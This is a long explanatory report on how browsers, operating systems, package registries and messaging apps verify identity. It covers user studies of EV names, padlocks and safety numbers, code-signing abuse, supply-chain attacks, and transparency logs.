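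The experiment imitates only one kind of attack, in which the fake site looks perfect and its address is identical or nearly identical to the real one. It provides little evidence about a fake PayPal page at an obviously wrong address, where a missing company name might prompt someone to look at the address. The team also could not measure every possible reaction, such as logging in with a throwaway password.

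### Fourteen displays

Thompson and colleagues used surveys for tests that would have shown users false information if run in the browser. They showed 1,837 people in the US and UK a screenshot of a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC and asked how comfortable they would feel logging in.

For 1,242 of these people, the team varied the country code beside the company name, as if someone had repeated Carroll's trick abroad. Some saw the correct code, some no code, and others the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. Comfort did not differ significantly between the groups. At most 8% of any group remarked on a strange code, and one of them wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." The other 595 saw either Safari's old display with the company name or its new one with a green address, again with no significant difference.

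In a third survey, 1,180 Americans answered questions about a Google login page whose address began with "accounts.google.com" but ended in "tinyurl.com". The ending identifies who controls the site, because whoever controls tinyurl.com can put anything in front of it. The team tried seven ways of showing the address, most of them designed to draw attention to the ending. Overall, 85% of participants said the site was Google and 13% identified it correctly. No design made people significantly less comfortable about logging in.

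None of the 14 displays tested, including the existing ones, produced a significant gain. Participants who felt comfortable mostly said it was because the page looked familiar or they trusted the company. They may have been careless because they weren't risking a real password. Thompson and colleagues think they were more careful than usual, because a question about comfort makes people look harder than they would at home.

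### The certificate industry's reply

Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome moved it to the site-information panel in September 2019, and Thayer (2019) announced that Firefox would move it in October. *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome*, in The Register, reports that Google moved the name because people did not act more safely when it was missing, which they would have to do for the name to protect them.

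Certificate companies, which charge more for EV, objected. Callan (2019), of Sectigo, argued in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them* that some users understood the company name and had now lost it. The PKI Consortium proposed a simpler display, the same in every browser, with green for a checked identity, black for none, and pop-ups to explain it. Even before the experiment, The SSL Store's *Re-Hashed* had conceded that EV depends on people noticing it, and concluded that the industry should "start explaining it better".

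The best evidence for EV certificates, which put the company name in the address bar, is that phishing sites hardly ever had them. The PKI Consortium cites research from RWTH Aachen University in which 0.4% of the certificates on phishing sites were EV, compared with 7% on harmless sites. By these figures, seeing a company name should lower a 1% chance that a site is phishing to about 0.06%, so the name was far more informative than the padlock.

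However, phishing sites almost never show a company name, so their visitors can usually learn only from its absence. Since 93% of harmless sites did not show one either, its absence should raise the same 1% suspicion only to 1.07%. To learn more from the absence, a customer has to remember that this bank normally shows its name and notice that it is missing. Chrome's users gave almost no sign of doing this.

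The PKI Consortium compares the display to a seat belt, which people notice when it's missing, but they notice because nearly every car has one. More training might help, though the existing evidence is discouraging. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people taught about the EV display did no better at spotting attacks. That study had only 27 participants and used an early version of the display, so the industry's proposal of a consistent, well-explained one remains largely untested.

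### What people read into the padlock

Chrome kept the padlock for four years after it dropped the company name. For *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, Felt, Reeder and colleagues surveyed 1,329 Chrome users between May and September 2015, each just after opening a website. The 733 users on an HTTPS site explained in their own words what the green lock meant. About 40% mentioned the connection, which is the best answer, and 36% mentioned security in general. Only about 3% wrongly said that the lock vouched for the website itself. The other 596 were on a plain HTTP site, where Chrome showed a white page symbol, and 21% of them knew that the symbol meant the site was not secure.

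These results probably overstate how well the public understands the padlock. The participants were volunteers, 90% of them men, and many had come from technology news sites. It is also unclear whether people who gave answers such as "security" meant the connection or the shop at the other end. Felt's team kept the lock for HTTPS, partly because users had already learned to look for it.

von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), also at Google, got a much less favourable result in *It builds trust with the customers*, a study with 1,880 participants. Only 11% gave the padlock its intended meaning and nothing more. Another 59% gave it that meaning and others besides, and 30% expected something else altogether. The additional meanings included that it was safe to enter data on the website (51%) and that the site respected the user's privacy (30%).

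Participants also had to decide whether to order plants from an unfamiliar web shop. Of those shown a padlock, 44% mentioned it, and 89% of these would have gone ahead with the order, compared with 69% of those who didn't mention it. When the researchers removed or replaced the padlock, about a quarter of participants remarked that it was missing, and only about a fifth of these would have gone ahead. Participants who mentioned the padlock may have differed from the others in other ways too, but many of them used it to judge the shop.

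In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral "tune" icon, which shows two sliders and opens the site's settings. HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117* (2023) quotes Google's explanation that HTTPS had become "the norm, not the exception". Google also cited a finding that only 11% of people understood the padlock's precise meaning.

The lock still appears in the menu behind the new icon, where it may also mislead people. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed participants the information in that menu. Among those who had noticed the missing padlock, the share who trusted the shop rose from about a fifth to 78%, although the information didn't indicate whether the shop would send the plants.

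### Where the checking went

Google Chrome's *CABF F2F 46 Chrome Browser Update* (2019) says that security features should be "invisible when you don't need them". Browsers now rely mainly on blocklists to spot phishing sites, and show a full-page warning when a site is listed. The lists miss some sites. In a 2018 test cited by the PKI Consortium, Google's list protected about 79% of users when a phishing site first appeared and 95% after two days, by which time most such sites have gone.

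Blocklists do not protect against false certificates for genuine domains. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for any Google site. Someone then used that certificate to intercept the connections of people in Iran, whose browsers mostly showed an ordinary padlock. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July but told neither the browser makers nor the public. The attack came to light in late August because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys to expect from Google and showed a warning to a user in Iran, who asked about it on a Google help forum. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

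Few other websites had their keys built into a browser. Google engineers therefore designed Certificate Transparency, which applies the idea of a transparency log to every public website:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate.
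4. The browser checks the timestamps and rejects a certificate without them. Chrome has required this for all new certificates since 2018.
5. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates that they did not order.

An intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar would now have to publish the false Google certificate in a public log, or Chrome would reject it. Google would probably notice the published certificate within hours. The logs are also useful in disputes. When Hardeman wrote that Comodo had revoked the Stripe certificate "fairly promptly", Carroll pointed to the certificate's public record and replied that the revocation had taken at least four months.

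If an authority behaves badly enough, browser makers stop trusting it. When Google followed Mozilla in withdrawing trust from DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates, O'Brien (2019) wrote on Google's behalf that the change would "require no user action".

In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. It said the two authorities had repeatedly broken the rules and had not made improvements they had promised. Chrome still accepted certificates with a log timestamp from before the end of July. Because the deadline depended on the logs' timestamps, neither authority could get around it by backdating certificates, as WoSign and StartCom had done. Most visitors to the affected websites would have noticed nothing unless a site's owner later installed a new certificate from one of the two, which made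 Chrome show a full-page warning.

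## Signed software

A program can usually read the files of the person who runs it, and an installer often asks for permission to make changes anywhere on the computer. A tampered copy can look exactly like the original. Operating systems therefore check signatures to find out who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed.

### How a publisher signs a program

Most Windows publishers use a Microsoft standard called Authenticode. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, describe how it works:

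1. The publisher applies to a certificate authority, which checks its identity and issues a certificate for its public key.
2. The publisher's signing tool hashes the finished program and signs the hash with the secret key.
3. The tool sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. This proves that the signing took place before the certificate expired.
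4. The publisher distributes the program with the signature, certificate and timestamp attached.

Windows hashes the program again, verifies the signatures and traces the certificate to a root of trust. The attested claim is that the holder of a certain key, whom an authority has identified by name, signed exactly this file. The claim does not cover what the program does.

Apple issues the certificates for Mac software itself. According to Apple's *Notarization*, it also requires developers who distribute an app outside the App Store to submit it for a scan for known malware. If the scan finds none, Apple issues a "ticket" attesting to this, which the developer attaches to the app. According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, the Gatekeeper component checks that a download comes from an identified developer, is notarized and has not been altered when the user first opens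 it.

| Program | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Windows, from the Microsoft Store | No warning |
| Windows, signed but new | A warning that the app is unrecognised, with the publisher's name |
| Windows, unsigned and new | "Windows protected your PC", and the user must choose "Run anyway" |
| Mac, signed and notarized | A request to confirm the first opening |
| Mac, not notarized, or altered since signing | A message that Apple "could not verify" that the app is free of malware, with a button to move it to the trash |
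| Mac, identified by Apple as malicious | "Malware Blocked" |

Windows also shows the publisher's name, or a note that the publisher is unknown, when a program asks for administrator powers.

In the fifth row, the user sees the same Mac message for an honest hobbyist's app that isn't notarized, an incomplete download and an app that a criminal has modified. Apple's instructions for telling them apart involve typing two commands into a terminal, which few laypeople will do. MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reports that Apple removed a shortcut for opening such apps despite the message, so users now have to go through the system settings. Like Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, this change steers people towards the safe choice without helping them understand it.

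### Malware with valid signatures

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Windows accepted the signatures because they were valid.

Kim and colleagues measured how common this was among ordinary malware. They started with antivirus reports from 10.9 million computers and narrowed them to 153,853 suspicious signed files. They counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products flagged it, which left 325. Of these, 189 had proper signatures, and 109 of those signatures were still valid when the researchers checked. These numbers are a minimum because the threshold was strict. With a threshold of five products, the total would have been 1,136.

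The other 136 files had malformed signatures, most of them apparently copied from honest programs. Any correct check rejects a copied signature, but the researchers found that adding one to known malware could stop 34 antivirus products from detecting it.

Kim and colleagues also identified 72 certificates whose keys had probably been stolen or misused, and 27 that authorities had issued to impostors. Eight of the 72 publishers confirmed the abuse, and five of them had not known about it. Code signing has no equivalent of the Certificate Transparency logs, so companies cannot easily look for certificates that impostors have obtained in their names.

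In a later and much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million malicious Windows files with signatures. Many were adware or had worthless signatures, but 228,206 were outright malware signed with a total of 11,797 certificates from trusted authorities. Windows' signature check gives the user the same result for these files as for legitimate software.

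Some criminals now pay others to sign their malware. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a group that had been selling this service since at least May 2025. The group used Artifact Signing, a Microsoft service that costs developers about $10 a month and issues certificates after an identity check. Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed the check with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group obtained more than a thousand certificates, each valid for 72 hours, and charged customers between $5,000 and $9,000.

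One customer bought advertisements aimed at people searching for Microsoft Teams. The ads led to a fake but signed installer that opened a back door into the victim's computer, and in some cases the attackers then installed ransomware. The certificate presumably named the person or company whose identity the group had stolen. A careful user might have wondered why a Microsoft program came from an unfamiliar publisher, but Chrome's experiment with company names suggests that few people would have looked.

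In May 2026 Microsoft revoked the certificates and disrupted the service. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that Microsoft's certificates accounted for a far smaller share of signed malware than of honest signed software, and suggested that Microsoft might be highly effective at preventing abuse. Their samples end in October 2024, about seven months before Fox Tempest's first known activity.

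Notarization has failed too. In 2020 Peter Dantini and the security researcher Patrick Wardle found that Apple had notarized malware disguised as an installer for Adobe Flash. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Notarization Process Repeatedly Approved Malware for Mac* (2020), this happened at least twice, with a common kind of malware. Missing common malware is worse than missing something new, because the scan should catch malware that is already known. Malwarebytes' *Apple’s notarization process fails to protect* (2020) questioned whether notarization was "less security and more security theater". Milan's *macOS Gatekeeper bypassed via two-stage malware chain* (2025) reported another program that exploited the process.

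Notarization still has some use despite these failures. Apple keeps a record of each notarized app's hash and can block an app that turns out to be malicious without waiting for a software update. Notarization also lets Apple examine an app before release, which a signature alone does not.

### Why old signatures may keep working

A website's certificate stops working when it expires. People use programs for much longer than a certificate lasts, so Windows continues to accept a signature if its timestamp shows that the publisher made it before the certificate expired. The same rule applies to malware, so a signature made with a 72-hour certificate can remain valid for years.

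Revoking the certificate is supposed to prevent this, but the authority has to choose a date from which the revocation applies. Suppose it issues a certificate in January, a thief steals the key in March and signs malware in April, and the authority finds out in September. If it sets the date to September, the April malware remains valid. If it sets the date to January, every legitimate program the publisher has signed with that certificate becomes invalid too. The right date is in March, but often nobody knows when the theft happened.

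Kim, Kwon and colleagues found in *The Broken Shield* (2018) that certificate authorities chose revocation dates that left signed malware valid, and that some revocations never reached users' computers. Newer data from Zhao and colleagues show that the first problem persists. Of the 1,354 revoked certificates they examined, all of which criminals had used to sign timestamped malicious files, authorities gave 322 a revocation date later than the first abuse, so 2,792 malicious files kept valid signatures.

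Certificate authorities had revoked only 17.6% of the 11,797 certificates used to sign malware. They mostly wait for someone to report abuse, and the rightful owner of a stolen key often doesn't know that anything is wrong.

In some cases revocation has become impossible. Windows accepts a revocation notice only if the authority signed it with the same intermediate key that it used to sign the certificate. Some authorities follow a standard that requires them to destroy that key after its own certificate expires, and can then no longer issue a notice that Windows accepts. Zhao and colleagues call these certificates "ghost certificates". They found 3,789 that met the conditions, 39% of the abused certificates that nobody had revoked. Some came from authorities that no longer exist, such as StartCom.

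As a result, 91,346 of the 228,206 malware files, or two in five, still passed Microsoft's signature verification tool. Antivirus software may stop them, but the signature no longer helps identify them as dangerous.

Publishers may also have good reasons to delay a revocation. In May 2026 attackers used a compromised open-source package to get into two OpenAI employees' computers, and from there into code repositories that contained the company's signing certificates. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the company found no sign of the certificates being misused. The company still decided to replace them, but it delayed fully revoking the old certificate for Mac apps until 12 June, about a month later, because macOS might otherwise have blocked newly downloaded, genuine copies of ChatGPT.

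OpenAI argued that the delay was safe because it had arranged for Apple to stop notarizing apps signed with the old certificate. A thief could sign a fake ChatGPT app, but macOS would block it unless the user overrode the warning. The argument seems reasonable, though it relies on the users who need protecting to heed that warning. OpenAI had already made this argument once that spring, after a malicious version of a programming tool ran in its signing process (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026).

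To a layperson, a legitimate request to replace an app because of a stolen certificate looks much like a scam. OpenAI told users to update within the app or from its official pages, and not to follow links in emails or advertisements.

### From names to reputations

A verified name means little to someone who has never heard of the publisher, so SmartScreen, the Windows component behind download warnings, also considers reputation. According to Microsoft's guide for developers, it checks whether people have installed the exact file without signs of trouble and whether its signature comes from a publisher with a good reputation. A new file can benefit from the reputation of the certificate used to sign it, but an unsigned program starts with no reputation after every update because its hash changes.

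This helps against a criminal who has just bought a certificate, whose name may pass every check but has no history. Extended Validation certificates for software used to bring a good reputation immediately. Microsoft has ended this, and now advises publishers in its guide not to pay extra for one just to avoid warnings. Publishers can find the rules confusing too. Betterbird (2026), a small open-source project, was still describing such a certificate as a way to gain instant trust.

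There is little direct evidence that reputation scoring works. Microsoft's guide gives no figures for how much malware the scoring stops. Kim and colleagues tested SmartScreen and Chrome's equivalent with a file that had a copied signature. Both blocked the file at first but let it through after a trivial change to its name. The file was a harmless calculator, so even the initial blocks show only that the systems flagged an unfamiliar program with a bad signature.

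Fox Tempest's prices provide some indirect evidence, because criminals would be unlikely to pay $5,000 for a signature if unsigned malware worked just as well. But the signature may help more against antivirus software than against SmartScreen. A better test would compare infections among users with and without reputation scoring, much as Google tested the company name in Chrome.

Reputation scoring may also make an established publisher's key more attractive to thieves, because malware signed with it can benefit from the publisher's reputation. Zhao and colleagues measured how long malware circulated between its signing and its first detection on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. The average was 66 days for malware signed with stolen keys, 39 days when criminals had obtained a certificate under an invented identity, and 25 days when they had used a stolen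 identity. These differences may have other causes, such as more skilled attackers. In 78% of the stolen-key cases, someone (presumably the rightful owner, in most cases) kept signing harmless programs with the same certificate, which would have made the abuse harder to spot.

New publishers lose users to the warning whether or not the system works. Microsoft says there is no exact threshold for a good reputation, but that it can take several weeks and "hundreds of clean installs". Suppose a program needs 500 installs and half the people who see the warning give up. The publisher then needs 1,000 downloads and loses 500 users before the warning disappears. A large company might get 1,000 downloads in an hour, but a program with ten downloads a day would need 100 days. If that program is unsigned and its author updates it every month, the warning will never disappear.

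Developers' accounts are anecdotal but consistent with this. One developer wrote in *Reputation with OV certificates and are EV certificates still the better option?*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, that most customers did not come back after seeing the warning. In another thread, *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, a developer reported that their signed apps still triggered warnings after seven weeks, and another participant's program stopped triggering them only after seven months.

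A publisher can lose even an established reputation through no fault of its own. Gregory N (2026), in *Trusted Signing*, reported that his company's programs began triggering warnings around 1 April, when Microsoft's signing service switched to a different intermediate certificate. He had not changed his account or the way he signed.

text/plain's *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024) advises publishers to sign all their products with a single certificate so that the good reputation accumulates in one place. The drawback is that a thief needs only one key to imitate every product, and revoking it can break all of them at once. Microsoft's recommended way to avoid warnings is to publish through its own store, where it signs the programs itself. This is convenient for users, but it makes Microsoft the judge of which software they can install without a warning.

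### Packages that programmers install

Programmers build much of their software from free packages that other people publish in online registries, such as PyPI for the language Python and npm for JavaScript. A package often depends on others, so one command can install code written by dozens of strangers. Programmers rarely check signatures, though they are far better equipped to do so than laypeople.

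For years, PyPI let authors upload PGP signatures with their packages. In PGP, an older system, people generate their own keys and no central authority vouches for them, so anyone who wants to check a signature must first find the right key. PyPI stopped accepting these signatures in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reports that authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public key server, and nearly half of the rest had expired or lacked usable identity information. Only 36% of the keys could be meaningfully verified. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

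Hardly anyone was checking the signatures either. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes an email in which Stufft said he knew of only one tool that did, the Linux distribution Debian's. In his experience, when a check failed, Debian's packagers often switched it off for that project or simply accepted the new key. Such a system can signal an attack only through a failed check, so it protects nobody if people respond this way.

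Some maintainers objected to this account. In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one argued that people had avoided the feature partly because PyPI's administrators had been talking about removing it for years. That may explain some of the decline from 2016, when 4% of uploads had signatures, but not why almost nobody checked the signatures that existed.

Sigstore, a newer system, removes the keys that people had trouble looking after:

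1. The author, or an automated build service, proves its identity through an existing account and generates a temporary key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the key to the account and expires within minutes.
3. The signing tool signs the package, records the signature in a public transparency log and discards the secret key.
4. Anyone who wants to check the package verifies the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the account with the one they expected.

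The author has no long-lived secret key that could be lost or stolen. In exchange, everyone has to rely on a handful of companies that verify identities, as the free-software news site LWN points out. The method works for any file, including those that make up an AI model.

Build provenance uses similar signatures to record how a package was made. The build service signs a statement naming the source repository, the version of the code and the instructions it followed. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a common framework for such statements. With trusted publishing, a registry accepts uploads directly from a project's registered build process, so the project no longer needs to store a password for publishing.

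According to PyCoder's Weekly, William Woodruff and others at the security company Trail of Bits wrote the standard that lets PyPI verify such attestations and publish them beside the packages. In the discussion *Removing PGP from PyPI (2023)*, Woodruff called getting users' own software to verify the attestations "the hard next step".

Provenance attests that a particular build process produced a file. Two attacks in 2026 showed that this doesn't guarantee the project's maintainers meant to release the file, though users may infer that they did.

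On 11 May an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used collection of tools for building websites, in about six minutes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) explains that the attacker ran code inside the project's automated build system and took the temporary credential that identifies the project to npm, the package registry. npm accepted the uploads as coming from TanStack's trusted publisher. TanStack's *Postmortem* confirms that the attacker stole no npm passwords and did not alter the publishing instructions. The packages contained malware that stole login credentials from the computers that installed them, including two at OpenAI.

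*TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security company CybelAngel, reports that these packages carried valid SLSA provenance and calls this the first documented case on npm. A second case followed three weeks later. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's account on 1 June, added malicious code to several of the company's repositories without review and had the official build process publish it. At least 32 packages were affected, with about 80,000 downloads a week between them. The provenance was again valid because Red Hat's own build process had produced the packages.

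Provenance still makes an attacker's work harder, since a stolen password is no longer enough to produce a convincing package. But a programmer can't tell from it whether the code is safe.

After its first incident, OpenAI had begun to introduce a much simpler precaution, a setting that makes computers wait before installing newly released packages. The two affected computers did not have it yet. Like SmartScreen, the setting lets other people encounter a new file first. If everyone waited and nobody examined new packages in the meantime, the delay would achieve nothing.

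### How a few experts can check for everyone

Someone who reads a program's source code still cannot be sure that the file on their computer came from it. Reproducible builds help experts check this. Compiling the same source code twice can produce two different files, because the tools may insert the current date, the name of a folder or a list in random order. Developers remove these differences so that the same code and tools always produce an identical file. Independent experts can then build the program themselves and compare its hash with that of the publisher's file.

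A hash mismatch may reveal an infected build machine. Kim and colleagues studied malware that infects programmers' computers and copies itself into the programs they compile and sign there. They calculated that it could spread from 180 such computers to 93,016 others. The publishers' signatures would be genuine, but an expert who rebuilt one of these programs on a clean computer would get a different hash.

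In the TanStack npm attack, the attacker interfered with the build system, so rebuilding the packages from the project's real source code would probably have exposed the malware. Red Hat's attacker put the malicious code into the repositories themselves. Even a perfect rebuild would have reproduced it, so somebody would have had to read the code to find it.

It also matters whether the experts are independent. Five matching hashes are no better evidence than one if everyone used the same infected compiler. Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose disciples believe whatever he says, since their agreement adds no evidence that he is right.

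An attacker can also send a malicious version to just one person. Suppose one user in 10,000 compares their copy with an independent build. If a million people receive the malicious version, about 100 will check it. If only one journalist receives it, the chance that anyone checks it is one in 10,000.

Binary transparency addresses this by recording software releases in a public log, as Certificate Transparency does for website certificates. The user's device refuses to install a version unless its hash is in the log, so an attacker who has stolen the signing key cannot target the journalist in secret. The publisher and outside experts can watch the log for a release that matches no public source code, without the journalist having to do anything.

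Ordinary users could hardly do this checking on their own devices. Educated Guesswork's *Do you know what your computer is running?* explains that a compromised phone can display the answer its owner hopes to see. Even taking a computer apart and reading its storage drive may not help, because the drive contains a small computer of its own that can return false data. Checking software before it reaches the device is more practical, as long as the device was not already compromised.

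Logs and reproducible builds only make it possible to catch an attack. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan released versions of xz, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, with a hidden back door. Jia Tan had spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of the tool. The code that activated the back door was in the official release files but not in the public repository, so anyone who compared the two could have found it. Nobody reported it until about five weeks later, when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual.

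## Checks that users are asked to carry out themselves: messaging codes, security keys and health certificates

Browsers and operating systems check signatures for the user. Some other systems leave part of the checking to ordinary people, who have to compare two numbers, inspect a device or scan a code. Encrypted messaging is the best-studied example.

### How a messaging service could swap the keys

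WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the recipient's phone can decrypt a message. Each phone generates a key pair and uploads the public key to the company's server. When Alice first writes to Bob, her app downloads Bob's public key from the server. No certificate authority vouches for this key, so by default Alice has to trust the server.

Suppose someone who controls the server sends Alice their own public key instead of Bob's. They can decrypt her message, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and pass it on. If they do this from the first message, both phones show an ordinary conversation. If they start later, Alice's app may tell her that Bob's key has changed, but the same notice appears whenever Bob buys a new phone.

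Signal's "safety number", which WhatsApp calls a "security code", lets Alice and Bob detect the swap. It has 60 digits in 12 groups of five. Half come from hashing Alice's public key and half from hashing Bob's. Each phone calculates the number from its own key and the key it holds for the other person, so the numbers differ if the server has given out a false key. Alice and Bob can meet and scan each other's QR codes, or read out the digits over a channel that the attacker does not control. Researchers call this comparison an authentication ceremony.

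### What happened when people tried it

Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, had 28 computer science students in Vienna chat on Signal with "Bob", a member of the research team. Partway through, the team swapped the keys. Signal stopped delivering messages and showed a notice that Bob had a new key. The team asked participants to verify Bob's identity and told them they could call him into the room.

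Seven participants compared the keys correctly and saw that they did not match. Only three of them suspected an attack, and three thought the app was malfunctioning. Thirteen others wrongly believed they had verified Bob. Six of them had accepted his new key without checking it, and four had met him or asked him questions. The real Bob would pass either test even while an attacker was reading his messages. The last eight didn't manage the comparison and didn't think they had, but five of them suspected this kind of attack. Signal's screen then showed two long keys without instructions, and the company has since changed it.

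People do much better when someone tells them what to look for. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) asked pairs of friends to send a credit card number through WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger and make sure nobody else could read it. Twelve pairs who received only general information about threats found and completed the authentication ceremony in 14% of attempts. Another 24 pairs also read slides explaining that both people must see the same key, though not where to find it. They succeeded in 79% of attempts, ranging from 63% in Messenger to 96% in Viber, which guides users through the comparison during a phone call. On average, the pairs took 3.2 minutes to find the ceremony and another 7.8 to complete it.

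Most of the pairs without the slides checked each other's faces on a video call or asked questions that only the friend could answer. These checks work against a stranger who has stolen the friend's phone, but not against someone who relays the friend's real answers. Nobody attacked the conversations in this study, so the 79% measures how many people could carry out the comparison, not how many would have noticed a mismatch.

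*The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (2023) tested whether people notice when two key fingerprints differ. The 162 online participants each compared 20 pairs of numbers with 20, 40 or 60 digits. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four differed in only one group of five digits, as if an attacker had searched for a key that gave nearly the right number.

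| Length | Median time to compare identical numbers | Near matches accepted | Identical numbers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 5.7 seconds | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 40 digits | 7.7 seconds | 30.9% | 2.7% |
| 60 digits | 10.7 seconds | 43.5% | 2.0% |

With 60 digits, 17 of 54 people accepted all four near matches. The paper correctly concludes that safety numbers are considerably less secure than people usually assume, but this is no reason to shorten them. An attacker needs about 2²⁹ hash computations to produce a near match for 20 digits, which is easy, and about 2⁹⁵ for 60 digits, which would be enormously expensive even for a government. Overlooking one group of digits reduces the attacker's work by a factor of 100,000, but the attack remains very difficult against the full-length number.

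Of the 184 people who finished the study, 22 accepted at least one pair of completely different numbers. The researchers excluded them as inattentive, which is reasonable in a study of number length. However, this less prominent result may matter more, because a simple key swap produces completely different numbers and requires no computation by the attacker. The participants earned $2 for a dull task, though, and someone worried about a real conversation would presumably look harder.

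Häring, Grohs and colleagues (2024), in *Can Johnny be a whistleblower?*, tried to make participants worry about impostors. The 18 participants played whistleblowers who had to send secret files over Signal to journalists whose business cards they held. Each could earn a €9 bonus but would lose all of it by sending the files to an impostor. A red banner in the app pointed to the authentication ceremonies. Every journalist was an impostor, so the right decision was to send nothing.

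Seven of the 18 participants sent the files to at least one impostor. Four of them saw that a number or QR code did not match and then asked the "journalist" in the same chat for the correct safety number. The impostor sent the number for that chat, so it matched the one on the participant's screen. Häring and colleagues observed that participants looked for a way to send the data rather than a reason not to.

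They also tested an alternative in which the contact logs in to an outside account, such as one at Microsoft, and the account provider signs a statement linking that account to the safety number. The user then only has to recognise an account name. Only one of the seven failures in the final version occurred with this method, but in a pilot with a cruder design, three of nine participants accepted slightly wrong account details.

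### Can a few careful people protect everyone?

Fifteen of those 18 participants had never checked a safety number in any app. Häring and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that few people do and that many don't know why they should. Messaging apps accept the first key they receive without encouraging users to compare safety numbers, and some participants assumed that the right phone number must lead to the right person. People with technical skills don't always check either. The study of number length cites a researcher who asked two organisations with several thousand computer-literate users about a similar check for remote logins. Staff at both organisations could not recall anyone ever doing it.

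There is an argument that it matters little if many users never compare codes. In January 2017 The Guardian reported that WhatsApp had a "backdoor", because its app accepts a contact's new key and re-sends undelivered messages with it before the sender has verified anything. *There is no WhatsApp 'backdoor'* (moxie0, 2017), a reply by Moxie Marlinspike, co-founder of Signal, whose encryption WhatsApp uses, argues that nothing on WhatsApp's server shows which users compare codes or have turned on notices about changed keys, so anyone who swapped keys would risk discovery by the users who check. If WhatsApp stopped each message until the sender approved the new key, someone controlling the server could tell from the pause who had the notices on and who could be attacked unnoticed.

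The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, agreed that "backdoor" was the wrong word. It still called the behaviour a vulnerability and wanted WhatsApp to offer a stricter setting.

The argument works well against mass surveillance, just as a few independent rebuilds can expose malicious software sent to everyone. If each target has a probability *p* of exposing the attack, the chance that at least one of *n* targets does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one person in 1,000 compares numbers, and three in seven of those recognise an attack when they see a mismatch, as in Schröder's experiment, *p* is about 0.04%. An attack on 10,000 people then has a 99% chance of exposure, and one on 1,000 people has a 35% chance.

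The chance for a single target is 0.04%. A whistleblower is more likely to check than most people, but over a third of Häring's participants failed to check despite having every prompt to do so. Deterrence also depends on what the attacker stands to lose. WhatsApp would suffer badly if a user caught it swapping keys, but a foreign intelligence service that had broken into the server might accept the risk of being caught once it had read the message it wanted.

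### Key transparency

Key transparency gives most of the checking to software. It applies the idea of a transparency log to the directory of users' keys:

1. The company records every new or changed key in a log, with phone numbers and usernames scrambled.
2. Auditors confirm that each version of the log correctly extends the previous one, and sign it.
3. Bob's phone regularly looks up his own entry and warns him if it contains a key that isn't his.
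4. Alice's phone looks up Bob's entry and compares it with the key it already has for him.

Meta built the system for WhatsApp as an easier alternative to comparing codes by hand. Apple followed in late 2023, and Signal in August 2026.

| App | What starts the check | Who checks the log |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | The app does it automatically | Cloudflare, and anyone else who runs the published proofs |
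| iMessage | The user has to turn the feature on | Users' own devices, and outside parties who choose to |
| Signal | The app checks the user's own entry, and the user taps a button to check a contact | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |

If a check fails in iMessage, the user sees a warning in the conversation, according to MacRumors' *iMessage Contact Key Verification Added in iOS 17.2 and macOS Sonoma 14.2* (2023). Signal shows a green tick and the words "Encryption verified" when a check of a contact succeeds.

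This helps an individual target most, because the target's own phone now checks for false keys every time, even if nobody else is careful. But it detects an attack only afterwards, when the attacker may already have read some messages.

Meunier and Galicer explain in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages* that Cloudflare, as WhatsApp's auditor, sees only hashes and checks that WhatsApp publishes one consistent sequence of versions. Yen (2026) points out in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* that Signal's auditors cannot tell whether an entry is accurate. If an attacker adds a false key for Bob in the proper way, it passes the audit, and Bob's phone has to catch it. Alice sees only that Bob's key has changed, so Bob has to warn her through another channel.

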